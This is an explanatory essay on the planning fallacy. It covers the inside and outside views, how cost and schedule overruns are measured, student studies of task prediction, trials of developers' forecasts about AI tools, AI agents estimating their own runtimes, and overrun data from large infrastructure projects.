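# Why plans rarely match outcomes: the planning fallacy and the limits of forecasting complex projects

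## What the planning fallacy is and how a plan is compared with its outcome

The planning fallacy is the tendency to believe that one's own project will go as planned while knowing that most similar projects ran late or over budget. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in the 1970s, and researchers have since looked for it in student theses, software, tunnels and opera houses. Kahneman had also experienced it in one of his own projects.

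In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recounts persuading officials at the Israeli Ministry of Education that high schools needed a course in judgment and decision making. He assembled a team of teachers and psychology students, along with Seymour Fox, a curriculum expert and dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education. After meeting on Friday afternoons for about a year, they had written a detailed syllabus and a couple of textbook chapters and had taught a few trial lessons. Kahneman then asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to give the ministry a finished draft. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

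Kahneman then asked Fox about other teams that had built a curriculum from nothing, and how much longer they had needed from the same stage. Fox said, with some embarrassment, that about 40% of them had never finished. As far as he could recall, the rest had needed another seven to ten years. When asked how this team compared, he said he thought it was a little below average. The team talked it over for a few minutes and carried on as before. The book took another eight years. By then Kahneman had left the team and the country, and the ministry had lost its enthusiasm for the textbook, which nobody ever used.

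This is weak evidence, because Fox was quoting from memory and Kahneman himself calls the closeness of the outside figures to the result "surely a fluke". Fox's first answer is interesting because he had written down a number in the same narrow range as everyone else's, although he knew of teams that had needed several times as long. He had not connected his estimate with those teams until Kahneman asked.

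### The inside view and the outside view

The vocabulary for Fox's two answers comes from Kahneman and Tversky's *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a technical report that they published as a paper in 1979. They distinguish singular information, which is evidence about the case at hand, from distributional information, which is knowledge of how similar cases turned out. For someone predicting the sales of a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales of other novels are distributional. They called working from the details and steps of a project the internal approach, and asking how long such projects usually last the external approach. These are now known as the inside view and the outside view.

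The curriculum team had some basis for its inside view. They knew how many chapters they had to write and how long the first two had taken, and the cautious ones probably added a few months. But the first chapters were easier than the rest, and the team wrote them when its commitment was highest. Divorces, illnesses and trouble coordinating with bureaucracies later caused delays that no one could have put in a schedule. The outside view accounts for such events without identifying them, because the final dates and costs of earlier projects already include the effects of whatever went wrong, as Flyvbjerg (2021) points out in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*. Forecasters call the set of finished projects with which they compare a new one its reference class. Fox's answer shows the risk of including only finished projects, since a list of completed curricula would have left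 out the 40% of teams that gave up.

Kahneman and Tversky thought an outside view was sometimes unavailable. Their examples of forecasting problems with little or no distributional information were the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date by which someone would find an effective cure for leukaemia. These questions concern how far an economy or a field of medicine will develop, rather than whether one team will finish its own work. A forecaster can learn a good deal about the next textbook from a record of late textbooks, but rather little about the date of a medical discovery.

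### A narrow definition and a wide one

In their 1977 report, Kahneman and Tversky described the planning fallacy mainly as an error in estimating time. They observed that scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take even when they have considerable experience of missing their own schedules. Wishful thinking might explain some of this, but the error frequently occurs even when people are penalized for it. Kahneman and Tversky attributed the error to neglecting distributional information, meaning data on how similar projects turned out.

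*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), which tested the idea in experiments with students, gave the definition that psychologists mostly use. People commit the fallacy when they are confident that their own project will proceed as planned while knowing that the vast majority of similar projects have run late. By this standard, Fox was the only member of the curriculum team who clearly committed the fallacy when he wrote down his estimate, because the others did not know the odds. After he told them, they continued with the project anyway.

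In 2003 Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo widened the term. They argued that people underestimate the costs and risks of their plans as well as the completion times, and overestimate the benefits (summarised in Flyvbjerg 2006, *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*). Flyvbjerg later came to see the narrow and wide concepts as so different that he and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed calling the wide one the "planning fallacy writ large". The two may differ less than the separate name suggests, since the 1977 report already mentions the underestimation of cost.

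A more serious difference is that Flyvbjerg's 2021 wording of the wide version no longer mentions what the planner knows. It describes only a tendency to underestimate costs, schedules and risks and to overestimate benefits and opportunities. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, include cost but keep the condition that the planner knows how similar tasks went, which seems the better choice. They sort the causes of forecasting errors into honest mistakes, deliberate manipulation and bad luck, and the planning fallacy falls only under honest mistakes. A bridge that costs twice its budget may be a case of any of the three, so one cannot infer the cause from the size of the overrun.

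### Plans, forecasts, targets and promises

A missed date does not always mean that somebody predicted badly. *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a chapter of an online textbook from OTexts, defines a forecast as the most accurate prediction possible with the available information, a goal as what one would like to happen, and a plan as a set of actions for making the forecast match the goal. In these terms, a target is a goal with a number or a date attached, and it may differ from what the person who sets it expects. A manager might choose a date that she thinks the team has a one-in-three chance of meeting, because she believes that a tight date speeds up the work. If the team misses it, she has not made a bad forecast.

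A promise is different again, because somebody else will rely on it. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018), a short book on how people estimate how long work will take, uses the example of a drive to the office. The most common driving time on the imagined route is about 30 minutes, but only about 30% of trips take 30 minutes or less, so a driver who promised someone to be there in half an hour would usually be late. To be 90% sure of arriving on time, the driver has to allow 55 minutes.

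People seldom say what their estimates represent. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen asked software developers to estimate how long a programming task would take, then immediately asked them what the number meant. All the developers had the same task and instructions.

| What the developer meant by the estimate | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The time if no unexpected problems arise | 37% |
| The most likely time | 27% |
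| A time with about even odds of being enough | 5% |
| A time very likely to be enough | 9% |
| Did not know | 22% |

The largest group had given a best case. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen conclude that much of what looks like bad prediction may be bad communication. This is plausible, though a client who budgeted for the best case still faces the overrun. Miscommunication does not explain the error made by Kahneman's team, whose estimates were meant as forecasts and were wrong. He asked his colleagues for them on paper, before any discussion, and they had nothing to gain from a low figure.

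### Measuring the miss

The usual measure is the overrun:

overrun = actual ÷ baseline − 1

The baseline is the dated estimate against which the outcome is measured. The curriculum project took eight years against a baseline of two, so its overrun was 8 ÷ 2 − 1 = 3, or 300%. A negative result means the project came in under its baseline.

Comparing a plan with its outcome takes only simple arithmetic, and nearly all the argument is about which estimate to use as the baseline. Suppose a tram line opens in January 2019 at a cost of 400 million. The city announced it in January 2010, gave final approval in January 2013 after the engineers had done a proper design, and started construction a year later. It had a new estimate at each point.

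| Baseline | Estimated cost | Expected opening | Cost overrun | Schedule overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First announcement, January 2010 | 200 million | January 2016 | 100% | 50% |
| Final approval, January 2013 | 320 million | January 2018 | 25% | 20% |
| Start of construction, January 2014 | 420 million | January 2019 | −5% | 0% |

Each schedule figure starts from the date of its estimate, so the line took nine years from the announcement instead of the expected six. An opponent of the mayor would be right to say that the cost doubled, and the builder would also be right to say that the line opened on time and slightly under budget.

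Real projects show the same pattern. Cantarelli, Molin and colleagues (2012), in *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects*, followed 37 projects through two phases. Between the formal decision to build and the start of construction, cost estimates rose by 19.7% on average. During construction, the projects came in 4.5% below the newer estimates, so planners look slightly pessimistic if only that phase is measured. Estimates had also typically grown by 63.4% between the first figure and the formal decision. In two case studies, researchers could date the informal decision, when politicians had in effect committed themselves, and the overrun from that point was four to five times as large.

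The size of an overrun depends on which budget is used as the baseline. *Megaprojects and Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Bruzelius and Rothengatter, 2003) measured overruns on the Great Belt and Øresund links, two large Scandinavian sea crossings, against the estimate at the decision to build, because that was the information the decision-makers had. The links' managers objected. They wanted to use a later budget, drawn up after politicians had approved design changes and the project companies had taken charge, and to leave out the cost of those changes, some of which served environmental protection. Both positions seem reasonable because the two baselines serve different purposes. The later budget is a fair test of how well the managers built the links, while the earlier estimate is needed to judge whether those who approved the project knew what it would cost.

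The choice of which budget to compare with the final cost can greatly change the size of the overrun. The Sydney Opera House had a public budget of 7 million Australian dollars and cost 102 million, an overrun of about 1,400%, which Flyvbjerg and colleagues call the world record. They also quote Kim Utzon, the architect's son, who says that the public figure was a political one, an eighth of the real budget, and that the real overrun was therefore only 100%. He is not a neutral source, and his own round numbers give an overrun nearer to 90%. But if he is roughly right, most of the 1,400% comes from the gap between what the planners expected and what the politicians announced.

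Two smaller problems complicate the comparison. Inflation alone will push the cost of a long project above a baseline set in old prices, and Cantarelli and colleagues give the mixing of nominal and inflation-adjusted prices as the main reason published averages disagree. The formula also cannot be applied to projects that nobody finishes, such as those of the teams Fox remembered as giving up, because there is no final figure to put in the numerator. For work that is nearly complete, researchers sometimes use an estimate instead. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) uses the latest estimate as the final cost once a facility is at least 75% built.

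### Bias and accuracy

An overrun describes one project. Forecasts for many projects can be judged by their bias and their accuracy, which people easily confuse. Bias is the average error after overestimates and underestimates offset each other, and accuracy is how small the errors are, regardless of direction. If one forecast is 10% too high and another is 10% too low, the bias is zero, but the average size of the error is 10%.

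A correction can therefore remove the bias without changing the accuracy. Suppose a team forecasts four tasks, finishes two exactly on time and finishes the other two late. The team calculates that it was 10 days late on average, so it adds 10 days to every forecast.

| Task | Forecast (days) | Actual (days) | Error | Forecast plus 10 | New error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 30 | −10 |
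| B | 30 | 30 | 0 | 40 | −10 |
| C | 40 | 50 | +10 | 50 | 0 |
| D | 50 | 80 | +30 | 60 | +20 |
| Average error, counting direction | | | +10 | | 0 |
| Average error, ignoring direction | | | 10 | | 10 |

The team has removed the bias, but the typical error is exactly as large as before because the change improved two poor forecasts and made two perfect ones wrong.

The correction is still useful. The four forecasts now add up to 180 days, which is how long the work took, so anyone who pays for all four tasks has the right budget. The largest error has also shrunk from 30 days to 20, which matters if one very late task does more harm than several slightly early ones. But a customer waiting for a single task, without knowing which kind it is, can expect the forecast to be as far off as before. The result was similar among the students Buehler and colleagues studied, whose deliberately pessimistic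 forecasts cut the average lateness from 21.6 days to 6.9 but left the typical error at about 23 days.

The direction of the bias varies more than the name "planning fallacy" suggests. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's review of the research found average errors of 20–30%, with about as much overestimation as underestimation. The optimism appeared in the larger jobs. Software projects of at least 100 working hours had a median overrun of about 20%, while forecasts for small software tasks were unbiased or too pessimistic. Adding 20% to every forecast will therefore tend to improve those for big projects and worsen those for small tasks.

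## Why people underestimate how long their own tasks will take

Much of the psychological research on the planning fallacy goes back to five studies that Buehler and colleagues published in 1994. University students were suitable participants because they had handed in many similar assignments and remembered being late. In a classroom survey, students said they had finished about two thirds of their earlier projects later than expected. The researchers wanted to know whether such people would still expect the next project to go to plan, and what they thought about while forecasting.

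### The five student studies

In the simplest study, an interviewer telephoned 37 psychology students in their final semester and asked when they would submit their honours theses. The course coordinator later recorded the actual dates. On average, the students expected to need another 33.9 days but took 55.5. They had also predicted a date assuming everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished by then. The averages leave out four students who had still not submitted two semesters later, so the real gap was wider.

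A thesis is an unusual piece of work, though, and the students may have been stating hopes or trying to impress the interviewer. Buehler and colleagues therefore asked 104 other students to name one academic and one non-academic task they meant to finish within a week, such as an essay or a bicycle repair. The researchers told some of them in advance that they would check the predictions against the results, but these students were just as optimistic. The students also believed their predictions. On average, they were 74% sure of finishing the academic task by the date they gave and 70% sure of finishing the other, roughly twice the share of tasks they finished by then.

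The table adds two further groups, one that thought aloud while predicting and one that had to complete a computer tutorial.

| Task | Predicted (days) | Actual (days) | Finished by the predicted time | Correlation of predicted and actual times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% | 0.77 |
| Academic tasks | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37.1% | 0.36 |
| Non-academic tasks | 5.0 | 9.2 | 42.5% | 0.48 |
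| School projects, thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 43.6% | 0.81 |
| Computer tutorial | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29.3% | 0.60 |

The last column gives the correlation between predicted and actual times, where 1 would mean that actual times rose exactly in step with predictions and 0 that the predictions contained no information about who would take longer. The correlation for thesis forecasts was 0.77, so they were a good guide to which students would finish first, even though most of the dates were too early. Multiplying every forecast by about 1.6 would have corrected the average and kept the students in the same order. The forecasts for everyday tasks were much less informative.

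For everyday work, deadlines were a better guide to when students would finish than the students' own predictions. Among the 62 students whose academic task had an outside deadline, the work was due in an average of 12.9 days. On average, they predicted that they would finish in 5.9 days and finished in 11.0. Their completion times correlated strongly with the deadlines (0.82), but their predictions correlated only weakly with them (0.23). The students who thought aloud made forecasts that followed the deadline closely and were only about a day too early, possibly because they had to write down the deadline before predicting.

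Buehler and colleagues asked 78 students to say every thought that came to mind while predicting when they would finish a school project, then sorted the thoughts in the 67 audible recordings. On average, 71% were plans for doing the work, such as which evening to start typing, and 15% concerned the deadline. Only 3% were about problems that might come up. Another 6% were about past successes, which supported an early completion date, and 1% were about past problems.

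This is good evidence that people forecast by planning, but weaker evidence that planning causes the error. Students who finished on time were not significantly more likely to have mentioned their past than those who finished late. But the students reported so few thoughts about the past that the study had little chance of detecting a link. People also do not report everything that influences them. These students seldom mentioned deadlines, yet their predictions followed the deadlines closely.

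### Recalling the past, and predicting for someone else

Buehler and colleagues ran an experiment that better tests whether people misjudge how long tasks will take because they ignore their past. They gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour, with a deadline of one or two weeks, and the computer secretly logged when each student finished. One group only predicted when they would finish. The researchers asked a second group to first describe how close to the deadline they usually finished such assignments, and to keep this in mind. The remaining students did the same, then connected their past with the tutorial by working out when they would finish if they behaved as usual and writing a plausible story, based on their own experience, of how that could happen.

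| | Prediction only | Recalled the past | Recalled it and linked it to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual days | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Average error, counting direction | +1.3 | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| Average error, ignoring direction | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Finished by the predicted time | 29.3% | 38.1% | 60.0% |

Recalling past tasks did not by itself correct students' predictions. Students wrote down that they usually finished about a day before the deadline, and a moment later predicted that they would finish several days before it. When they had to relate their past experience to the current task, their predictions were no longer too optimistic on average, because some students had become too pessimistic. As with the worst-case thesis forecasts, the typical prediction was as far off as before, and the correlation between predicted and actual times was not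 reliably higher.

It is also unclear why the exercise worked. The students did not simply predict their usual finishing time, since their predictions still fell about four days before the deadline. They may have reasoned that something was bound to get in the way, or writing any gloomy story might have had the same effect. Buehler and colleagues acknowledge that no group wrote such a story without reviewing the past.

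Relying completely on their memories would not have helped the students either, because it would have made their predictions for this task too pessimistic. They recalled finishing past assignments an average of 1.3 days before the deadline, which implies 12.7 days for those who had two weeks to do the tutorial. Those students took 9.1 days. The past assignments may have been longer or duller than the tutorial, or the students may have remembered their performance as worse than it was.

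The last study tested whether people are equally optimistic about others. Each of 123 new participants received information about one student from the prediction-only group and forecast when that student would finish the tutorial. On average, these observers predicted 8.5 days, while the students had predicted 5.5 and took 6.8. The observers' overestimate was slightly larger than the students' underestimate. Their typical error was 2.7 days, compared with 1.8 for the students, though that difference could be due to chance.

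Nearly half of the observers mentioned the student's past record, compared with 2% of the students themselves. But this explains only part of the observers' caution, because those who saw only the student's plans still predicted 8.0 days. More than half of that group wrote about possible obstacles, compared with a tenth of the students. People seem more likely to consider what could go wrong when they read someone else's plan than when they make their own.

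### Three explanations for the optimism

The students could all describe their past experience when asked, but they neglected it when making predictions. One explanation is that people treat each earlier delay as a special case. In the think-aloud study, Buehler and colleagues asked students to explain a time they had finished later than they predicted and a time a friend had. Raters judged the students' reasons for their own delays to be more temporary and more specific to the project than their reasons for the friend's. In the tutorial experiment, students who finished late also gave more temporary and specific reasons than students who finished on time. Someone who was late because the printer broke has no reason to expect another delay unless she notices that something similar happens nearly every time.

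The researchers doubted this evidence. The students in the think-aloud study chose which of their failures to describe, and may have picked exceptional ones. In the tutorial experiment, the punctual students may have had steadier lives, in which case both groups explained their results correctly. But later work confirms that people can know about their optimism without correcting for it. Friesdorf (2020), in *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, a dissertation that Buehler supervised, asked 322 people how late or early they usually finished compared with their predictions. They reported being slightly late on average, but those who knew they tended to finish late did not make less optimistic forecasts for their current project.

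In 2005, the psychologists Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie offered a different account, arguing that people do consult the past but remember tasks as shorter than they were. A person who recalls a two-hour job as taking 90 minutes will predict 90 minutes for the next one, and her error will look like optimism. Roy and Christenfeld tested this in two experiments in *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration* (2007). They found similar biases in remembered and predicted durations, and experience with the task affected both in the same way. People did not underestimate the duration of tasks that were new to them. This counts against the view that people ignore their past experience, because if they did, having experience should not change their predictions.

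The memory account also implies that correct information about past durations should make forecasts more accurate. In *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008) told students the measured duration of their earlier work before asking them to predict how long counting sheets of paper or writing an essay would take. In another experiment, they told people in places such as fast food restaurants and video arcades how long others had taken. Accuracy improved in all three experiments. Buehler and colleagues had less success when they asked students to recall their own past, probably because those students had to rely on memory instead of measurements.

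Still, misremembered durations cannot account for most of the delays in the 1994 studies. The tutorial took about an hour, so a student who finished it two days late had mainly misjudged when she would do it. Under the memory account, people should not underestimate new tasks, yet students writing their first thesis finished three weeks later than they predicted. The memory account fits forecasts of working time, measured in minutes or hours of continuous effort. Neglect of interruptions better explains errors in forecasting finishing dates, which depend on everything else a person has to do.

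A third possibility is that people underestimate their tasks because optimism benefits them. In *Optimal Time-Inconsistent Beliefs*, the economists Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker model a person who must divide a task between two periods without knowing exactly how much work it will take. Believing that the task is easy makes the present more pleasant, since there is less to dread, but it also leads the person to do too little at first and cram later.

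A little optimism about a task can do more good than harm. Suppose a job needs 20 hours over two days, and the unpleasantness of a day's work grows with the square of the hours. An accurate planner works 10 hours each day, for a total unpleasantness of 100 + 100 = 200. An optimist who expects the job to take 18 hours works 9 on the first day and has 11 left for the second, for a total of 81 + 121 = 202. The optimist's work is only 1% more unpleasant overall, but throughout the first day the optimist expected a second day worth 81 instead of 100, and so had 19% less to dread. Larger errors add more unpleasantness relative to the dread they remove. Someone who expects 10 hours works 5 and then 15, which raises the total by a quarter to 250. The person in the model therefore does best with moderate optimism.

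If this account is right, rewards for finishing quickly should make forecasts more optimistic, and rewards for accurate forecasts should make them less so. Brunnermeier and colleagues cite experiments from 1997 that found both effects. They also cite evidence that people grow less confident as the moment of performance approaches, which their model implies for people who have not bound themselves to a deadline. These findings support the theory, but they would be stronger evidence if they had come after it. The model also implies that people who set themselves a deadline should become more optimistic as time passes, which still looks like a real test.

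The 1994 data only partly fit this account. Observers had none of the work to dread and, as the account predicts, were not optimistic, but the account does not explain why they were too pessimistic. Buehler and colleagues raise the idea at the end of their paper that optimism could also be useful because it spurs people on, but their own tutorial experiment does not support this. Students who linked their past experience to the task predicted that they would finish about a day and a half later than the others predicted, yet both groups finished at about the same time. Moving the deadline from one week to two, however, delayed the average finish from 4.3 days to 9.1. An hour-long tutorial is a poor test of motivation, and a similar experiment with theses might have a different result.

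These accounts are compatible, because Brunnermeier and colleagues explain why a person might benefit from optimism but leave open how the mind produces it. Selective memory and convenient excuses would each produce such optimism.

### When people overestimate, and how well the findings have held up

Whether people underestimate a task depends partly on its length. In Roy and Christenfeld's *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration* (2008), which used tasks lasting between 1 and 15 minutes, people tended to overestimate tasks under about two minutes and underestimate longer ones, both when remembering and when predicting. This extends to predictions a pattern that the physiologist Karl von Vierordt described in 1868 for judgments of past durations. The pattern would arise if people were unsure how long things take and drew their guesses towards a middling value. The two-minute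 turning point probably depends on the range of tasks that someone has in mind. The software forecasts in Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's review also shifted towards underestimation as the jobs grew larger.

Later researchers have repeatedly found this optimism in everyday projects. *Backward planning*, a paper on whether planning backwards from the deadline helps, lists studies from 1997 to 2012 that observed it in personal, academic and work-related tasks. In an overview for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Buehler describes the effect as remarkably robust across personalities and cultures. He writes that conscientious people finish well before procrastinators, but both groups typically expect to finish sooner than they do.

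Buehler has spent his career studying this effect, but Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's broader review found a more even mix of errors. Much of the disagreement may come from what researchers ask. Studies in Buehler's tradition mostly ask when someone will finish a project that they have to fit around the rest of their life. Research on time estimation often asks how many minutes or hours of work a task needs. Someone can estimate those hours correctly and still predict the wrong completion date.

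### Developers who expected AI to save them time

Plans often assume that a new tool will speed up the work, and a trial with software developers shows how wrong that assumption can be. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran the trial for METR, an organisation that studies what AI systems can do, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and improve. The developers listed 246 real tasks from these projects. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI tools before a random draw decided whether they could use AI for it. Most of those who used AI worked with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and models from early 2025.

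The developers forecast that AI would make their tasks take 24% less time, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. After the study, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

To estimate the effect, Becker and colleagues had to allow for some tasks being harder than others. They fitted the equation

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

where T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast without AI, and ε is whatever the rest of the equation leaves unexplained. The forecast serves as a measure of difficulty. The percentage change due to AI is then e^β − 1, so the 19% slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.17. Without this adjustment the gap is 34%, partly because the draw happened to assign slightly harder tasks to the AI group.

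Like the students' forecasts, the developers' were informative. Forecast and actual times had a correlation of 0.59 for tasks done without AI and 0.64 for tasks done with it. The developers also had some sense of where AI would help, since it did not slow them down on the tasks where they had forecast the largest savings. Their forecasts averaged 106 minutes for tasks done without AI and 87 minutes for tasks done with it. The average of two hours per task and the 34% gap suggest that the actual times were roughly 100 and 135 minutes. By that rough calculation, the developers' forecasts for tasks without AI were about right on average, and nearly all their optimism was about how much AI would help.

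This is not quite the planning fallacy, because the developers had no record of similar tasks timed with and without AI that they could have ignored. Their belief afterwards is harder to excuse, although each developer did each task only once and so could not compare how long it took with and without AI. With AI, they spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time writing prompts, waiting, and checking the output. Some said the work felt easier, and they may have mistaken ease for speed, although the evidence for that is anecdotal.

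Outsiders did no better when Becker and colleagues described the study to them. The 34 economics experts predicted time savings of 39%, and the 54 machine learning experts predicted 38%. Observers in the tutorial experiment had been more cautious than the people doing the work, but they knew the deadline, usually had a personal record to consult, and had seen many students hand in work late. Nobody had comparable experience of AI tools in mature software projects.

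The slowdown was specific to its setting. The developers knew their code extremely well, their projects averaged more than a million lines, and the AI assistants lacked much of the unwritten knowledge that the work required. The estimate was also imprecise because the study had only 16 developers, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues warned that better models might soon speed up the same developers.

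That is probably what happened. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

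Neither figure reliably measures the benefit of AI, because many of the developers and tasks that stood to gain most were missing. Some developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they would not want to do without it, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to report their time. METR concludes that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, and that its estimates are likely too low.

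The second trial therefore makes the slowdown out of date as a description of AI tools, but the finding that developers misjudged how much time they had just saved still stands. The two trials also show that forecasting a task can be quite separate from forecasting a field. In early 2025, developers greatly overestimated how much AI would help with the task in front of them, but the tools were improving so quickly that the measured slowdown had probably disappeared within a year.

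### AI agents predicting their own runtimes

AI agents now do much of this work, and they make a different error. An agent is a language model with software that lets it run commands, edit files and continue through many steps. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three agents how long they would need for each of 222 tasks, ranging from exam questions to software engineering and research. In separate runs, it measured how long the agents worked on the same tasks with no time limit.

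| Agent | Median forecast (minutes) | Median runtime (minutes) | Forecasts that were too high | Typical miss | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 6 | 83% | 3.8 times | about 3 times too high |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 10 | 66% | 2.9 times | 1.4 times too high |
| Fable 5.1 | 15 | 13 | 63% | 2.6 times | 1.3 times too high |

A forecast of twice the runtime and a forecast of half the runtime count equally toward the typical miss. Astra and Fable have a modest bias but miss widely in both directions, so dividing all their forecasts by a constant would not help much. Sol overestimates more consistently, which would be easier to correct. All three agents gave longer forecasts for longer tasks, roughly in proportion to the runtimes.

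An agent's runtime ends when it stops, whether or not it has solved the task, so an agent that gives up early will seem to have overestimated the time it needed. Giving up early probably explains only a small part of the overestimates. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for a set period, making the period about 16 times longer improved the result on only about a quarter of the tasks.

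Some earlier models overestimated even more. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) gave four models 68 short tasks, most of which the larger models finished in seconds. GPT-5's median estimate was about six times the actual duration, and GPT-4o's was about 3.6 times. Two small open models underestimated, with median estimates of 55% and 78% of the actual time, and their estimates were not reliably related to how long the tasks took. One of them overestimated easy tasks and underestimated hard ones, much as people do with short and long durations.

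Whether the models overestimated or underestimated also depended on how the work went. On six multi-step tasks with access to tools, GPT-5 finished each in about a minute or less, after overestimating the time by factors of about 6 to 26. GPT-4o got stuck on four of the six, ran for about ten minutes on each of those, and had underestimated the time for three of them. An agent that normally overestimates can therefore still miss a deadline when it gets stuck.

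Garikaparthi attributes the errors to what models can learn from text. Their training text includes a great deal about how long people take to do things, but a prompt doesn't show how fast the model is running, and the same answer may take 4 seconds on one machine and 20 on another. GPT-5's overestimates shrank when he set it to reason for longer, apparently because the work then took closer to the estimated time. However, human durations cannot fully explain the estimates of newer agents. In a preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, an earlier version of Fable and Sol both gave estimates three to four times longer for a skilled professional than for themselves.

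Students disregarded their own record of lateness, while an agent starting a new session usually has no record of its earlier runs. Agents do use such information when they have it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked agents how long a finished task had taken. Sol's answers were typically within 7% of the truth when it could see the session's timestamps, but were off by a factor of more than five after the researchers removed the timestamps and other clues to the time.

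## How far large projects miss their budgets, dates and promised benefits

One might expect a government planning a railway to forecast better than a student planning her first thesis, because it has engineers, accountants and the records of earlier railways, while she has little to go on except her own plans. Most of the evidence on whether it does comes from Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning scholar who has collected the outcomes of large projects since the 1990s, and some of the rest comes from his critics.

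### The 2002 study of transport projects

Earlier researchers had compared planned and actual costs for a few dozen projects at a time, and they disagreed about whether the estimates were reliable. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) gathered 258 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects from 20 countries, worth 90 billion US dollars. They compared each project's actual cost with the estimate at the decision to build, adjusting for inflation. When that estimate was missing, they used the closest one available, typically a later one, which tends to make the overrun look smaller.

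Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects, and the average overrun was 28%. The last column of the table comes from Flyvbjerg's *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2005) and covers a partly overlapping set of 25 rail and 183 road projects.

| Type | Projects | Average cost overrun | Standard deviation | Traffic compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 44.7% | 38.4 | −51.4% |
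| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 33.8% | 62.4 | no figure |
| Roads | 167 | 20.4% | 29.9 | +9.5% |
| All | 258 | 27.6% | 38.7 | |

For roads, and for bridges and tunnels, the standard deviation of cost overruns (a measure of how widely they vary) is larger than the average overrun. Adding 20% to every road budget would correct the average underestimate but still leave many budgets badly wrong.

The traffic figures are a rough measure of benefits, because a railway does little good if few people ride it. Rail lines carried about half the passengers that planners had forecast. In Bangkok, planners of the elevated Skytrain expected more than twice the traffic it got, and its platforms were too long for the shortened trains it ran. The 12 urban rail projects for which Flyvbjerg had both cost and passenger figures cost 40% more than planned and carried 48% fewer passengers, so the construction cost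 per passenger was roughly 2.7 times what planners had expected. Road traffic forecasts had little bias, but half of them were too high or too low by more than 20%.

Cost forecasts also did not seem to improve over time. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* reports no relation between the size of an overrun and the year of the decision to build, and Flyvbjerg and his co-authors concluded that costs were as badly underestimated as they had been 10, 30 and 70 years before. They took this as a sign of deliberate deception, reasoning that honest forecasters would have improved. But they knew the year of the decision for only 111 projects, and the overruns varied so much that a moderate improvement could have gone undetected. They also found no trend in a second test, which used the year of completion for 246 projects, so a large improvement is unlikely.

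### A database of 16,000 projects

Flyvbjerg's collection has since grown to over 16,000 projects of 23 types, including dams, mines, computer systems and Olympic Games. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares costs for the 11,011 of them, in 126 countries, that allowed a like-for-like comparison. Of these, 5,596 went over budget, and the other 49% or so cost no more than estimated.

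That is much better than the 14% in the 2002 study, but the record is worse when dates and benefits are counted too. Flyvbjerg's 2023 book with the journalist Dan Gardner, *How Big Things Get Done*, reports that 91.5% of projects ran over budget, over schedule or both, according to a review in strategy+business, *Why do large projects go over budget?*. Only 0.5% met their budget and schedule and also delivered the promised benefits, as Flyvbjerg told Thought Economics in *Only 8.5% of projects meet or exceed their time and budget expectations*.

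| What the project achieved | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| Met its budget | 49% |
| Met its budget and its schedule | 8.5% |
| Met its budget and its schedule, and delivered its benefits | 0.5% |

These shares probably come from different subsets of the database. If they are still comparable, about 40% of all projects kept to their budget but finished late, so lateness is the more common failure. The test is also strict. A project that opens a week late fails it, and so does Boston's Big Dig, a road tunnel that opened a decade late and 275% over budget.

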